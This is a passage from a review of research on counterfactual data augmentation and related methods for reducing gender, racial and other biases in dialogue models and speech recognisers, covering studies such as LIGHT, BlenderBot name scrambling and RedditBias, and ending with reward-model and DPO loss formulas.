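Fine-tuning a chatbot on a modest set of altered dialogues takes far less computation than retraining it from scratch. Two studies from Facebook AI Research used this approach and produced the best early evidence for augmentation. Dinan and colleagues added swapped and newly written dialogues to the fantasy-game dataset LIGHT, and their final model was less offensive than the original and about as engaging. Two years later, Smith and Williams almost eliminated one measure of gender bias in BlenderBot, a much larger chatbot, by mixing up the names in its training conversations. Both are real improvements, but the first depended heavily on a technique other than augmentation, and the second largely disappears when speakers reveal their gender with a noun instead of a name.

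### Five models trained on LIGHT

Dinan and colleagues took the same Reddit-trained model and fine-tuned it in five ways:

- The baseline learned from the original LIGHT dialogues.
- The CDA model learned from the originals and their gender-swapped copies.
- The collected-data model learned from the originals and new dialogues that workers wrote with more balanced characters.
- The control-token model learned from the originals, with a label attached to every message.
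- The combined model used all three methods.

The collection added 2,629 personas (the counts in the paper's table add up to 2,979) but only 507 dialogues. Although the workers were asked for diverse characters, they wrote three times as many men as women.

A control token is a special symbol that specifies what kind of reply the model should write. Before training, a program sorted the human replies by whether they contained no gendered words, only male words, only female words, or both. It then attached the matching token to the message each reply answered, so that the model learned which kind of reply follows which token. When the model is in use, somebody has to choose the token. The neutral one should produce a reply without gendered words.

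The published version of the study gives separate results for each method. In the table below, F1 measures how many words the model's reply shares with the human one, from 0 to 100. The other columns cover only conversations where the human reply was of the stated kind.

| Replies written by | Gendered words, where people used none | Gendered words, where people used only female ones | Male share of gendered words, where people used only male ones | Male share, where people used only female ones | F1, all replies |
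|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 4.03% | 100% | 0% | – |
| Baseline | 2.37% | 2.44% | 90.3% | 78.0% | 11.42 |
| CDA | 0.88% | 1.20% | 68.6% | 56.2% | 11.62 |
| Collected data | 2.76% | 4.59% | 86.4% | 72.1% | 10.44 |
| Control tokens | 0.14% | 4.80% | 98.1% | 2.7% | 11.38 |
| Combined | 0.14% | 5.84% | 97.9% | 7.1% | 11.99 |

### Fewer kings but no more queens

CDA alone made the model's language more balanced without any visible loss of quality. With the four groups of conversations weighted by size, male words fell from about 88% of the model's gendered words to about 68%, slightly below the 73% in the human replies. F1 rose a little, though it is a crude measure of quality because a good reply may share few words with the human one. Even so, this is a much better result than Liu and colleagues got from CDA on Twitter and Reddit.

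The balance improved only because the CDA model used fewer male words. On the same rough calculation, which assumes replies of similar length in every group, male words fell from 2.4% to 0.7% of the model's words, while female words stayed at 0.3%. People used male words 1.3% of the time and female words 0.5%, so the CDA model used both less often than people did.

Swapping doesn't remove gendered words from the training data, so their disappearance from the program's replies is a side effect. It may happen because the program searches for the most probable wording. Suppose the next word in a conversation is "king" with a probability of 50%, "friend" with 40% and "queen" with 10%, so the program writes "king". After training that includes swapped copies, "king" and "queen" have 30% each and "friend" still has 40%, so the program writes "friend" instead of either gendered word. This would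 happen mainly where the earlier conversation gives no clue to the person's gender.

CDA also did not make the model better at working out whom a conversation was about. The baseline's gendered words were 90% male where people had used only male words and 78% male where they had used only female ones. CDA lowered both figures by about 22 points, so the 12-point difference remained. Most of the CDA model's gendered words were still male even where people had used only female ones.

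Part of CDA's effect was to counteract the effect of LIGHT itself. Before fine-tuning on LIGHT, the Reddit model's male share in those female-only conversations was 53%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 78%, while fine-tuning with swapped copies raised it only to 56%.

With the collected dialogues alone, the model used more gendered words than the baseline in all four groups of conversations, and F1 fell by one point. Where people had used both male and female words, the male share rose from 80% to 87%. Dinan and colleagues report these results in their table, but write that each method improved on the baseline in gendered words, male share and F1.

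The collection was probably too small to affect the balance much, since it was only about 6% of the size of the original dataset. Even if every gendered word in it were female, the male share of gendered words in the training data would only fall from 73% to about 69%. The lower F1 is harder to explain. The new dialogues may differ in style from the test conversations, or the drop may be due to chance, since the study trained only one model of each kind.

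### What the control tokens add

The control-token and combined models look far better than the others, but the program gave them a token matching the human reply to each test message. A model that writes female words after receiving the "female words only" token is following an instruction rather than inferring that the conversation is about a woman. In real use, nobody knows in advance which words the best reply will contain.

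Adding augmentation to the control tokens raised F1 from 11.38 to 11.99, the highest of the five models. Where the human replies contained both male and female words, the male share of the model's gendered words rose from 46% to 51%, almost exactly the human figure. Where they contained only female words, the male share rose from 2.7% to 7.1%, and the model overused gendered words more than it did with control tokens alone. The claim that the methods work best in combination therefore holds for similarity to human replies, but only partly for gender balance.

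Dinan and colleagues also tested the combined model with the same token for every message, as a real chatbot would have to run. With the neutral token, gendered words made up no more than 0.24% of its output in any group of conversations, and F1 was 11.61, the highest of the four fixed settings and still above the baseline. F1 fell to 10.57 with the token for female words, 10.60 with the token for male words, and 9.79 with the token for both.

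### Who gets the credit for fewer offensive replies

A classifier flagged 10.4% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 13.0% of replies by the people whose dialogues the model had learned from and 14.3% of the baseline's. Dinan and colleagues did not run this test on the CDA, collected-data or control-token models, so it is unclear how much each of the three methods contributed to the reduction.

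Later work at the same laboratory suggests that control tokens could account for the whole effect. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) added the four tokens to BlenderBot and fine-tuned it without any swapped or specially collected dialogues. They tested it on messages from Reddit and ConvAI2, a dataset of ordinary chat between personas.

| BlenderBot version | Offensive replies, Reddit | Offensive replies, ConvAI2 |
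|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Token for no gendered words | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| Token for female words only | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| Token for male words only | 8.6% | 1.9% |
| Token for both | 9.6% | 2.1% |

All four token settings use the same trained model, so the extra fine-tuning can't be why only the neutral setting halved the rate on Reddit. The drop seems to come from avoiding gendered words. This makes sense because many insults are gendered, and Xu and colleagues note that offensive remarks about women are especially likely to contain gendered words or swearing.

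The improvement was limited to ordinary messages. When crowdworkers tried to provoke the chatbot, judges found 55.6% of its replies acceptable with the neutral token and 55.0% without it. Xu and colleagues still recommend the technique because people found the two versions equally engaging (50% preferred each).

Augmentation may still have helped reduce offensive replies on LIGHT, but checking this would require separate offensiveness figures for the CDA and control-token models. A control token alone can reduce offensive replies by an even larger proportion on a bigger chatbot, so the 10.4% figure is weak evidence that swapping gendered words or collecting dialogues makes replies less offensive.

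### What the human judges compared

Dinan and colleagues had crowdworkers hold 100 conversations with the baseline model and 100 with the combined model. Other people then read pairs of conversations and chose the one in which the model was more engaging, or the one in which its gender was harder to guess. The second question served as an indirect measure of bias, because asking directly about sexism had worked less well. Judges found the combined model's gender significantly harder to guess (p < 0.01) and the two models about equally engaging.

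The combined model ran with the neutral token throughout. It is hard to guess the gender of a speaker who almost never says "king", "queen", "he" or "she", so the first result largely confirms that the token worked. It is weak evidence of whether the model would treat a female character with respect. The second result is more useful, because avoiding gendered words could easily have made the conversation bland, and apparently it didn't. With only 100 conversations per model, though, a modest loss of quality could have gone unnoticed. The human evaluation did not include CDA alone.

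Whether the neutral setting is fair depends on the definition. It does well on equal treatment under swapping, since the model has few gendered words left with which to treat men and women differently. It would do badly by Sicilia and Alikhani's measure of equal correctness, because it would leave out a needed "she" or "he" for nearly every woman and man.

*Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* (2020) describes a chatbot that talks about pictures and had no safeguard against misgendering the people in them. The same kind of token cut the share of replies with male words by a factor of about nine and the share with female words by a factor of about four. A chatbot that can't reliably tell the gender of someone in a photograph should probably avoid gendered words, but that reason doesn't apply to a conversation about a queen, whose gender is already known.

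### Scrambling names in self-chats

Smith and Williams studied a subtler bias, in which the topic of a conversation changes with a speaker's name. They had two copies of BlenderBot talk to each other for twelve turns. The first speaker opened with "Hi! My name is", followed by one of 383 names. Each copy also received a random persona, such as a children's librarian who wears glasses. Because the personas had nothing to do with the names, any link between name and topic had to come from the model.

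The words that came up disproportionately often after a woman's name included "fashion", "romance", "waitress" and "mall", while those after a man's name included "finance", "poker", "salesman" and "fisherman".

Smith and Williams measured gender bias with a classifier that guessed the first speaker's gender from each line after the introduction. If the lines carried no information about gender, the classifier would be right 50% of the time. They subtracted 50 from its percentage accuracy and called the result classifier bias. The original BlenderBot, with 2.7 billion parameters, had a classifier bias of 1.40, meaning the classifier was right 51.4% of the time. That bias is small in any single conversation but could add up over millions. Smaller versions had less bias, at 0.20 with 400 million parameters and 0.57 with 90 million.

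Name scrambling is CDA for names. It works in three steps:

1. The chatbot produces a large number of self-chats that begin with a name.
2. A program replaces the first speaker's name with another one, chosen at random. A chat about fashion that began with Danielle may now begin with Josh.
3. The chatbot trains on the altered chats, in which the name no longer predicts the topic.

Name scrambling, unlike word swapping, requires no list of pairs. "King" has an obvious counterpart in "queen", but there's no reason to pair Danielle with Josh rather than James.

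Smith and Williams also fine-tuned a control model on self-chats with the names left alone, a comparison missing from Liu and colleagues' CDA experiments.

| Measure | Original | Control (no scrambling) | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier bias, speaker gives a name | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| Classifier bias, speaker gives a gendered noun | 2.92 | 2.47 | 2.32 |
| Difference in word use by gender | 0.098 | 0.103 | 0.035 |
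| Difference in word use by gender and race | 0.145 | 0.254 | 0.043 |
| Offensive lines | 0.23% | 0.19% | 0.18% |

Scrambling worked very well for names, removing 86% of the classifier bias compared with the control (0.15 against 1.10). The original model showed the same bias of 0.15 for names that are only weakly associated with one gender. Comparing the scrambled result with the original model's 1.40 would overstate the effect of scrambling. Even the difference between the original model and the control may not be due to the control's extra training, because the original also chose its words by a different procedure that forced longer replies.

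Scrambling did not make the conversations noticeably worse. Crowdworkers preferred talking to the scrambled model in 53% or 54% of comparisons with the original, depending on which speaker they judged, and found it more human in 48% or 51%. Each figure is based on at least 400 comparisons, and none differs significantly from 50%. The judges who most favoured equality between groups and those who least favoured it gave similar ratings.

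### From names to nouns

The success did not carry over to another way of revealing gender. Smith and Williams changed the opening line to one such as "Hi! I am an elderly woman", which combines an adjective with a gendered noun. Classifier bias in the original model was now twice as high, at 2.92. It was 2.47 in the control, which had no scrambling, and 2.32 in the scrambled model, so scrambling itself removed only 6% of the bias that remained in the control.

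Scrambling names teaches the model that "Danielle" doesn't predict talk of fashion. A difference remains because scrambling leaves the word "woman" in place in the training conversations, along with whatever the model associates with it. Some of this difference may be legitimate. A speaker who has just called herself a woman may reasonably go on to mention being a mother, and the classifier would count that as bias.

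Methods that target the conversation instead of the name transferred better, but they had drawbacks. Unlikelihood training penalizes the model for words it uses disproportionately with one gender. Its more thorough version lowered classifier bias for nouns to 1.26, but crowdworkers found its first speaker more human than the original's in only 44% of comparisons, a significant loss. A control token for avoiding one-sided vocabulary lowered the bias for nouns to 1.75, and judges slightly preferred the result to the original. However, the token was meant to reduce the difference in word use by gender, and it raised that difference from 0.103 in the control to 0.150.

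Smith and Williams also tested the models on pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. On one benchmark, the original model assigned a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence in 63.8% of the pairs, where 50% would mean no preference. The figure was 58.4% for the control and 56.7% for the scrambled model. Most of the improvement therefore came without scrambling, and with 497 pairs, the difference between the control and the scrambled model could easily be chance.

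The gap between names and other signals of gender seems to extend beyond BlenderBot to newer models. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. The right answer never depended on the user's gender or race. The requests signalled gender through a first name, an explicit label or the user's earlier conversations. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model favoured men with one signal and women with another, by more than sampling error could explain.

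Names were a reasonable choice for measuring bias, since their results never went against the majority of the signals for gender. Tonneau and colleagues got nearly identical patterns from three name lists with little overlap, although *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) warns that findings depend on which names a researcher picks. The kind of signal mattered more than the choice of names. For race, GPT-5.2 correctly identified Black users in 99.3% of cases when given an explicit label, but in only 9% to 36% when given just a name. If gender works similarly, a remedy that deals only with names treats one of the weaker signals. However, Tonneau and colleagues did not try to reduce any bias, so Smith and Williams's experiment remains the direct evidence on transfer.

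### A welcome side effect on race

Name scrambling was meant to reduce gender bias, but it also made the model's word use more equal across races. Smith and Williams tested this with 732 names in eight groups, associated with men or women who are Asian American or Pacific Islander, Black, Hispanic or white. They assigned each word to the group with which it occurred most often, measured how strongly it was skewed towards that group, and combined the results into a single number. This number fell from 0.145 in the original model to 0.043 with name scrambling.

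Scrambling names also reduced racial bias, even though the names were sorted only by gender, because a random replacement breaks every association a name has. If a chat that began with Latonya now begins with Martha, the name no longer predicts anything, whether the original association was with gender, race or age. A method that swapped each name for one of the other gender but the same race would probably not have this benefit.

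The original model sometimes reacted unpleasantly to names. It tended to call Black names "pretty" and Asian ones "interesting", and in one chat a speaker named Latonya had to explain how to pronounce her name. Smith and Williams measured only the overall distribution of words after scrambling, so their figures don't show whether such remarks became rarer.

### A harmful one from the model's own output

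By contrast, the control model's difference in word use across gender and race rose from 0.145 to 0.254 after it was trained on its own conversations with the names unchanged. The difference by gender alone hardly changed, so the gender figures would not have revealed the increase.

Nearly all of the increase comes from one of the eight groups, the words that occurred most often with white women's names. Their overuse rose from 10.6% to 23.2%. Without this group, the combined figure would have gone from 0.099 to 0.104. The cause could be as narrow as one type of reply. The original BlenderBot often answered "Hi! My name is Martha." by demanding in capital letters why she had said that name, and a model trained on such replies may well produce more of them. The control and the scrambled model also choose words by a different procedure from the original, which may have contributed.

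Later experiments support the general worry that a model can strengthen its biases by training on its own text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 professional biographies and then on biographies it had written. They measured the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised a person's profession, combined over 28 professions. The score was 13.2 after training on the human biographies and rose to between 15.8 and 17.5 after one round of training on the model's own text, in all four versions of the experiment.

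After five rounds, three versions scored between 17.9 and 19.4. The fourth had fallen back to 13.5, but this was hardly a recovery, because its accuracy at recognising professions had also fallen, from 80% to 72%. The scores are also noisy. In one version the score went from 17.4 to 14.2 and then to 18.3 in successive rounds, and training on the human biographies had itself raised the score from 10.3 to 13.2. Proskurina and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters and did not use conversations, so the size of the effect in a current assistant is unknown.

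Other work suggests the same. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) cites an earlier finding that bias grew by 15% to 30% when a model repeatedly continued its own text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that each round of training on generated data compounds the bias from the previous round.

The source of the dialogues therefore matters for augmentation, as well as the swap. Smith and Williams trained both models on BlenderBot's own conversations, and only the one with unchanged names became more uneven, so scrambling more than cancelled the harm. But they ran only one round, and scrambling removes only the associations that depend on the first speaker's name. Any stereotype tied to a word such as "woman" or "nurse" stays in the generated text, and the model trains on it again.

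## Effects on stereotypes and groups that were not the target

When Smith and Williams scrambled names to reduce gender bias, racial bias fell too. Other methods have had worse effects on groups they did not target. In *REDDITBIAS*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) tested four of these methods on a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations. CDA removed the chatbot's bias against Jews and Muslims. The chatbot initially had no significant bias on race, gender or sexual orientation, but all four methods tended to make it associate negative stereotypes with white people, men and heterosexuals.

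### Five biases in Reddit comments

Barikeri and colleagues listed terms for five disadvantaged groups and used sociological literature to list negative stereotypes about each. They searched Reddit for comments that contained both and kept those shorter than 150 characters. Three annotators then marked whether each comment expressed the stereotype. They also separately judged the words around the group's name, because a harmless comment can contain a biased phrase. For example, "He just thinks all blacks are criminals" criticises a prejudice but contains the biased phrase "all blacks are criminals".

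| Groups compared | Comments annotated | Biased comments | Biased phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews and Christians | 2,112 | 1,099 | 1,196 |
| Muslims and Christians | 1,802 | 1,159 | 1,191 |
| Black and white people | 3,000 | 2,620 | 1,270 |
| Women and men | 2,976 | 2,081 | 2,026 |
| LGBTQ and straight people | 1,983 | 1,119 | 1,189 |

A fourth person relabelled 100 of the comments. Agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a fair number of the labels are debatable.

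To measure bias, Barikeri and colleagues replaced the group in each test phrase with its dominant counterpart, so that "everyone knows jews are greedy" became a sentence about Christians. They measured the model's perplexity on both versions (lower means more predictable), removed outliers, and compared the averages with a t-test. A negative t value means the stereotype had lower perplexity when it was about the disadvantaged group. They counted the bias as significant if the p-value was below 0.05.

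### DialoGPT before and after treatment

The chatbot was the smallest version of DialoGPT, with 117 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 147 million Reddit comments and their replies, after filtering out many offensive phrases. It still showed statistically significant bias against Jews and Muslims. Its gender bias also ran in the stereotypical direction, but was not significant, and its biases on race and sexual orientation ran slightly, but not significantly, in the opposite direction. Barikeri and colleagues suggest that the filter removed much of the open racism and homophobia, whereas religious stereotypes, such as Jews playing the violin, often contain no offensive words.

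They then trained a separate copy of the model for each method and bias type:

- **CDA** trained the model on the biased phrases and on copies about the dominant group.
- **Hard debiasing** added a penalty when the model's internal representation of a word like "dangerous" leaned towards either group.
- **Attribute distance debiasing** added a penalty when "dangerous" was closer to "Muslim" than to "Christian", or the reverse.
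- **A debiasing loss** added a penalty when the model gave the two group names different probabilities in the same position.

After CDA or hard debiasing, neither the bias against Jews nor the bias against Muslims was significant. Attribute distance debiasing left the bias against Muslims significant, and the debiasing loss left the bias against Jews significant.

In the other three comparisons, the methods tended to reverse the direction of the bias. Barikeri and colleagues give the examples of "criminal" becoming associated with "caucasian", "nurse" with "father" and "sinful" with "heterosexual". They report that the reversal was significant in "a few cases" among the twelve combinations of method and bias type. For CDA, the firm result is therefore that the two religious biases lost significance, and the reversal is better described as a tendency. Even the firm result is limited, because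 a bias can lose significance without changing much, and the researchers don't report a test of the change itself.

The three examples also differ in how much they matter. It is worse for a model to learn a prejudice, such as associating white people with crime, than to lose a stereotype about women by associating fathers with nursing, which insults no one.

### A second hostile sentence

The CDA in this experiment differs from the swapping that Dinan and colleagues applied to whole dialogues. The training data contains only phrases that annotators had marked as biased, and CDA swaps the groups in only one direction. If "that Muslim is dangerous" is in the data, CDA adds "that Christian is dangerous", so the model trains on two hostile sentences instead of one. No sentence in the data describes Muslims as kind. Barikeri and colleagues had also listed favourable descriptions, but they did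 not use them for CDA.

The perplexity test could miss the harm. Suppose the model gives a hostile sentence a probability of 4 in a million when it is about Muslims and 1 in a million when it is about Christians, and training on both versions raises each probability to 10 in a million. This would count as a complete success on the test because the gap is gone, even though the model is now more likely to insult either group. Detecting this form of levelling down would require measuring how often the model produces hostile replies.

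A model that starts out unbiased and trains on equal numbers of insults about two groups should stay roughly unbiased, so the extra hostility doesn't by itself explain over-correction. The word pairs could contribute to it. For sexual orientation, "gay", "gays", "lesbian" and "lesbians" all become "straight". If 50 insults are about gays and 50 about lesbians, the copies contain 100 about straight people, and "straight" appears in hostile sentences twice as often as "gays" or "lesbians". This can't be the whole explanation, because the gender list mostly pairs words one to one, and the other three methods, which add no copies, also over-corrected.

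Barikeri and colleagues did not include a control model trained on the original phrases alone, so their results don't separate the effect of the swapping from the effect of training on insults. They warn that people could use debiasing methods to make a model more biased.

### Did the conversations suffer?

The best argument for CDA here is that the model performed almost as well after treatment. One test was dialogue state tracking, which means recording what the user has asked for, such as a cheap hotel in the north. DialoGPT's F1 score was 0.944 before treatment and between 0.946 and 0.948 after CDA. In a second test, the model wrote replies, and their overlap with human ones fell only slightly, for instance from 1.58 to 1.50 (on a scale of 0 to 100) in the version treated for bias against Jews. The variety of word pairs stayed within 0.2 points of the original 33.5. By contrast, Liu and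 colleagues found that CDA more than halved a similar score on Twitter dialogues.

These results offer limited reassurance, because Barikeri and colleagues trained every model further on data for each task before testing it, which could have repaired damage from CDA. The scores show that the treated models could still learn the tasks, but not how they would have replied straight after treatment. The treatment was also light, with two passes through roughly 1,400 to 3,000 short phrases. Two of the other treated models did much worse at state tracking, with F1 scores of about 0.69.

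The dataset also has weaknesses. Its religion list replaces "arabs" with "americans", which changes nationality rather than faith. Elsewhere, the dataset replaces "bisexual" with "monosexual", a word so rare that a model may assign the swapped sentence a low probability for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, warn that with natural text it is hard to tell whether a bias comes from the model or from the data. This is a particular problem for DialoGPT, which was trained on Reddit data that may include some of the original phrases but probably few of the swapped ones. Barikeri and colleagues acknowledge that their gender category covers only women and men and that they did not study combinations such as gender and race.

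### Spillover in newer language models

Spillover is a change in one kind of bias caused by an attempt to reduce another. Most recent experiments on it use methods other than augmentation. An exception is *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), which used StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. A closely related text, *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025), describes the comparison between untreated models, models with ordinary fine-tuning, and models fine-tuned on data augmented using T5, a text-generating model. Augmentation reduced racial bias by 30%, but gender bias ended up worse than in either of the other two sets of models.

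The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning makes this better evidence than most, since extra training alone can't explain the result for gender. But the data contained far more prompts about race, which is the study's explanation for why race improved most. The result may show what happens when augmentation includes few examples about one group, and doesn't necessarily mean that improving fairness for one group reduces it for another.

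The most informative experiment on gender, in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026), used preference training with multiple-choice questions from the BBQ benchmark. In one, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must say who is a good teacher. When the text gives no relevant facts, the right answer is "Not answerable". When it says that the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, the right answer is the man. Paraschou and colleagues turned 3,847 gender questions into pairs of a right and a wrong answer and trained three models to prefer the right one. They then tested the models on other gender questions and eight other subjects, plus questions about transgender people, which they kept separate.

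Overall accuracy rose for every subject in all three models. The next table covers only the ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell.

| Accuracy before and after gender training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 88.6% → 99.4% | 69.6% → 89.4% | 99.4% → 100% |
| Race or ethnicity | 88.7% → 95.3% | 68.5% → 80.1% | 94.8% → 96.3% |
| Transgender people | 89.0% → 93.5% | 66.4% → 70.4% | 96.3% → 97.0% |
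| Disability | 76.9% → 79.1% | 50.8% → 46.8% | 91.1% → 95.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 92.4% → 92.3% | 73.4% → 67.8% | 94.5% → 94.2% |
| Physical appearance | 88.8% → 77.8% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 88.1% → 85.7% |

(Two of Qwen's starting figures, for transgender people and sexual orientation, follow from its overall results. The paper's own breakdown gives 83.3% and 96.3%, which contradict those results.)

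The models got worse at ambiguous questions about physical appearance in all three cases, and Llama also got worse on disability and sexual orientation. The spillover on race was beneficial. The losses were not visible in the overall scores because accuracy on unambiguous questions rose sharply. Mistral's accuracy on unambiguous questions about physical appearance, for example, rose from 47.3% to 72.5%.

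Plausibly, the training made the models more likely to name a person. This improves accuracy when the text contains the answer but lowers it when the text doesn't, unless the model has also learned to distinguish these cases, as it did for gender. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the extra wrong answers followed stereotypes or went against them, so a fall of 11 points means more guessing but not necessarily more prejudice. Paraschou and colleagues also had no control model trained on neutral questions in the same format.

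Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four methods of reducing bias on ten models with one to seven billion parameters in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. Two methods removed a "bias direction" from the model's internal activations, one edited its parameters, and one added an instruction to the prompt. They used each method on each model to target gender, race, religion and profession bias separately, which gave 160 combinations, and measured all four types of bias each time. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of the combinations, while the scores for the other three worsened significantly in 31.5% of cases.

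Those scores multiply a measure of language ability by a measure of fairness, so some of the drop may reflect weaker language ability rather than new prejudice. The religion test had only 78 examples, so one changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points. When ranking the methods, Chand and colleagues counted any fall in the stereotype score as a success, even if it fell below 50, which would mean that the model had over-corrected and now preferred anti-stereotypes.

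Instructions can increase even the bias they are meant to reduce. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model's bias in favour of women grew slightly when the prompt told it to ignore gender and race. The instructions also moved the models' answers further from their answers to prompts that left out gender and race.

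### Combinations of groups and non-binary people

Swapping gender but not race can turn one stereotype into another. If a dialogue describes a Black woman as loud and aggressive, the swapped copy describes a Black man that way, and "aggressive" is on the RedditBias list of stereotypes about Black people in general. The copy would make the data more balanced by gender but strengthen the racial stereotype. No published experiment appears to have measured how often this happens in swapped dialogues.

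Tests of untreated models show that averages for men and women can hide larger differences within a gender. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) scores net bias in decisions for combinations of three genders and five racial or religious groups, with 0 meaning no net bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores average −2.4 points for men and −1.6 for women, but the scores for women range from −11.0 for Hispanic women to +7.2 for Black women. A remedy could remove the small difference between the averages without reducing the much larger differences among women.

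Researchers have started to build tests for such combinations. *HInter* (2025) changes two attributes of a person in a text at once and looks for biases that don't appear when either is changed alone. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) adds a race to questions about gender, and a gender to questions about race, to see whether this aggravates or masks a bias. Researchers could use either method to compare a model before and after augmentation.

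There is even less evidence on how augmentation affects non-binary people. Barikeri and colleagues placed them in the LGBTQ category, where the test pairs "transgender" with "cisgender" and has no non-binary pronouns. The gains for transgender people in the BBQ experiment are encouraging but small, Llama's was not significant, and they provide little evidence about pronouns. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) tested pronouns in five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and found that most were still prone to gender bias based on a person's name. Swapping names between men and women, like swapping pronouns, leaves out people who use "they". *Neutrality Bites* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, fine-tuning on pronouns such as "xe", but cautions that text that looks gender-neutral may still represent people unequally.

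### Altered voices

A voice assistant usually turns speech into text before it replies, so any recognition error becomes part of the message the dialogue system receives. The word error rate measures these errors as the number of wrong, missing and added words per 100 words spoken. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) surveys several attempts to lower this rate for under-represented speakers by altering recordings, the spoken equivalent of swapping words.

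In *No Pitch Left Behind*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023) trained a speech recogniser on 504 hours of TED talks, about 70% of them by men. During training, a program gave some recordings a pitch typical of the other gender and shifted the resonances of the voice by 20%. Under the "Random" rule, it altered half of the recordings and chose a male or female target at random. Under the "Opposite" rule, it altered 70% of the men's recordings and 30% of the women's, always changing the speaker's apparent gender.

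| Word error rate | No alteration | Random | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, larger test set | 8.51 | 7.67 | 7.70 |
| Men, larger test set | 10.79 | 10.50 | 10.59 |
| Women, smaller test set | 8.72 | 8.10 | 8.40 |
| Men, smaller test set | 6.59 | 6.62 | 7.02 |

The Random rule lowered women's errors by 9.9% and 7.1% in relative terms and did men no real harm. On the larger test set, women already had fewer errors than men, so the gap widened from 2.3 to 2.8 points. This seems a poor reason to call the rule a failure, since both groups benefited.

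The Opposite rule significantly raised errors on men's speech in the smaller test set. Fucci and colleagues describe its training data as perfectly balanced, but their percentages imply that 70 of every 100 recordings sound female. Women made 30 of the 100, and 21 of those still sound female. The program makes another 49, recorded by men, sound female. If they applied the rule as described, it reversed the original imbalance, which may explain the extra errors on men's speech.

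Equal numbers of men and women in the training data don't guarantee equal error rates either. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) reports error rates for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, after fine-tuning on real recordings with different shares of women. The gender gap in word error rate was 1.47 points with 10% women, 0.09 with 60% and 1.89 with 100%. With no women it was −0.06, but that model was not the best for either gender.

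Results were worse for accents. In *Synthetic Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Klumpp, Chitkara and colleagues (2023) converted recordings of American English into seven other accents, with 53 hours per accent. They tried the converted speech with a recogniser trained from scratch and with HuBERT, which was pretrained only on native speech. The table shows the effect of adding one accent at a time.

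| Word error rate | Arabic accent | Hindi accent | Mandarin accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no added accent | 24.7 | 23.5 | 33.9 |
| From scratch, Arabic added | 23.4 | 23.3 | 33.5 |
| From scratch, Mandarin added | 24.9 | 23.5 | 32.7 |
| HuBERT, no added accent | 26.9 | 26.9 | 34.2 |
| HuBERT, Arabic added | 31.2 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
| HuBERT, Mandarin added | 27.8 | 30.0 | 37.5 |

The recogniser trained from scratch improved on whichever accent Klumpp and colleagues added. HuBERT got worse on all three accents, including the added one, except when they added Hindi, which slightly lowered its errors on all three. Adding Arabic accents raised HuBERT's errors on accented speech but lowered them from 16.9 to 16.0 on the harder of two American English test sets, so it widened the gap between native and non-native speakers. They suggest that HuBERT needed accented speech in its initial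 training.

The synthetic recordings may be part of the problem. Lin and colleagues point out that voice conversion tends to change rhythm and speaking rate along with the intended attribute, and that its artefacts could replace one bias with another. But uneven benefits also occur without synthetic speech. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025), a fairness training objective lowered Whisper's errors for all 26 accent groups, while it improved another recogniser, Seamless, on almost every accent, but not on Urdu-accented or Indian English.

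## Studies of current chatbots

No published study isolates the effect of data augmentation in a current AI assistant. Researchers have trained small open models on gender-balanced data and audited commercial assistants whose training data is secret. Several audits found that models favoured women, the reverse of the bias that augmentation usually targets. Augmentation is one possible cause, but general fine-tuning, the original training text and weaknesses in the tests could also produce this result.

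### Where augmentation enters now

CDA works on an assistant's instruction examples, each of which pairs a request with a good answer, much as it does on ordinary dialogues.

After the instruction examples, most assistants learn from preference data. Each item consists of a request x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Often a separate reward model learns to score answers by lowering

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

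where r is the score and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Reinforcement learning then steers the assistant towards high-scoring answers. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant itself by lowering

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

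Here π is the probability the assistant gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy made before this training gives it, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected answer does.

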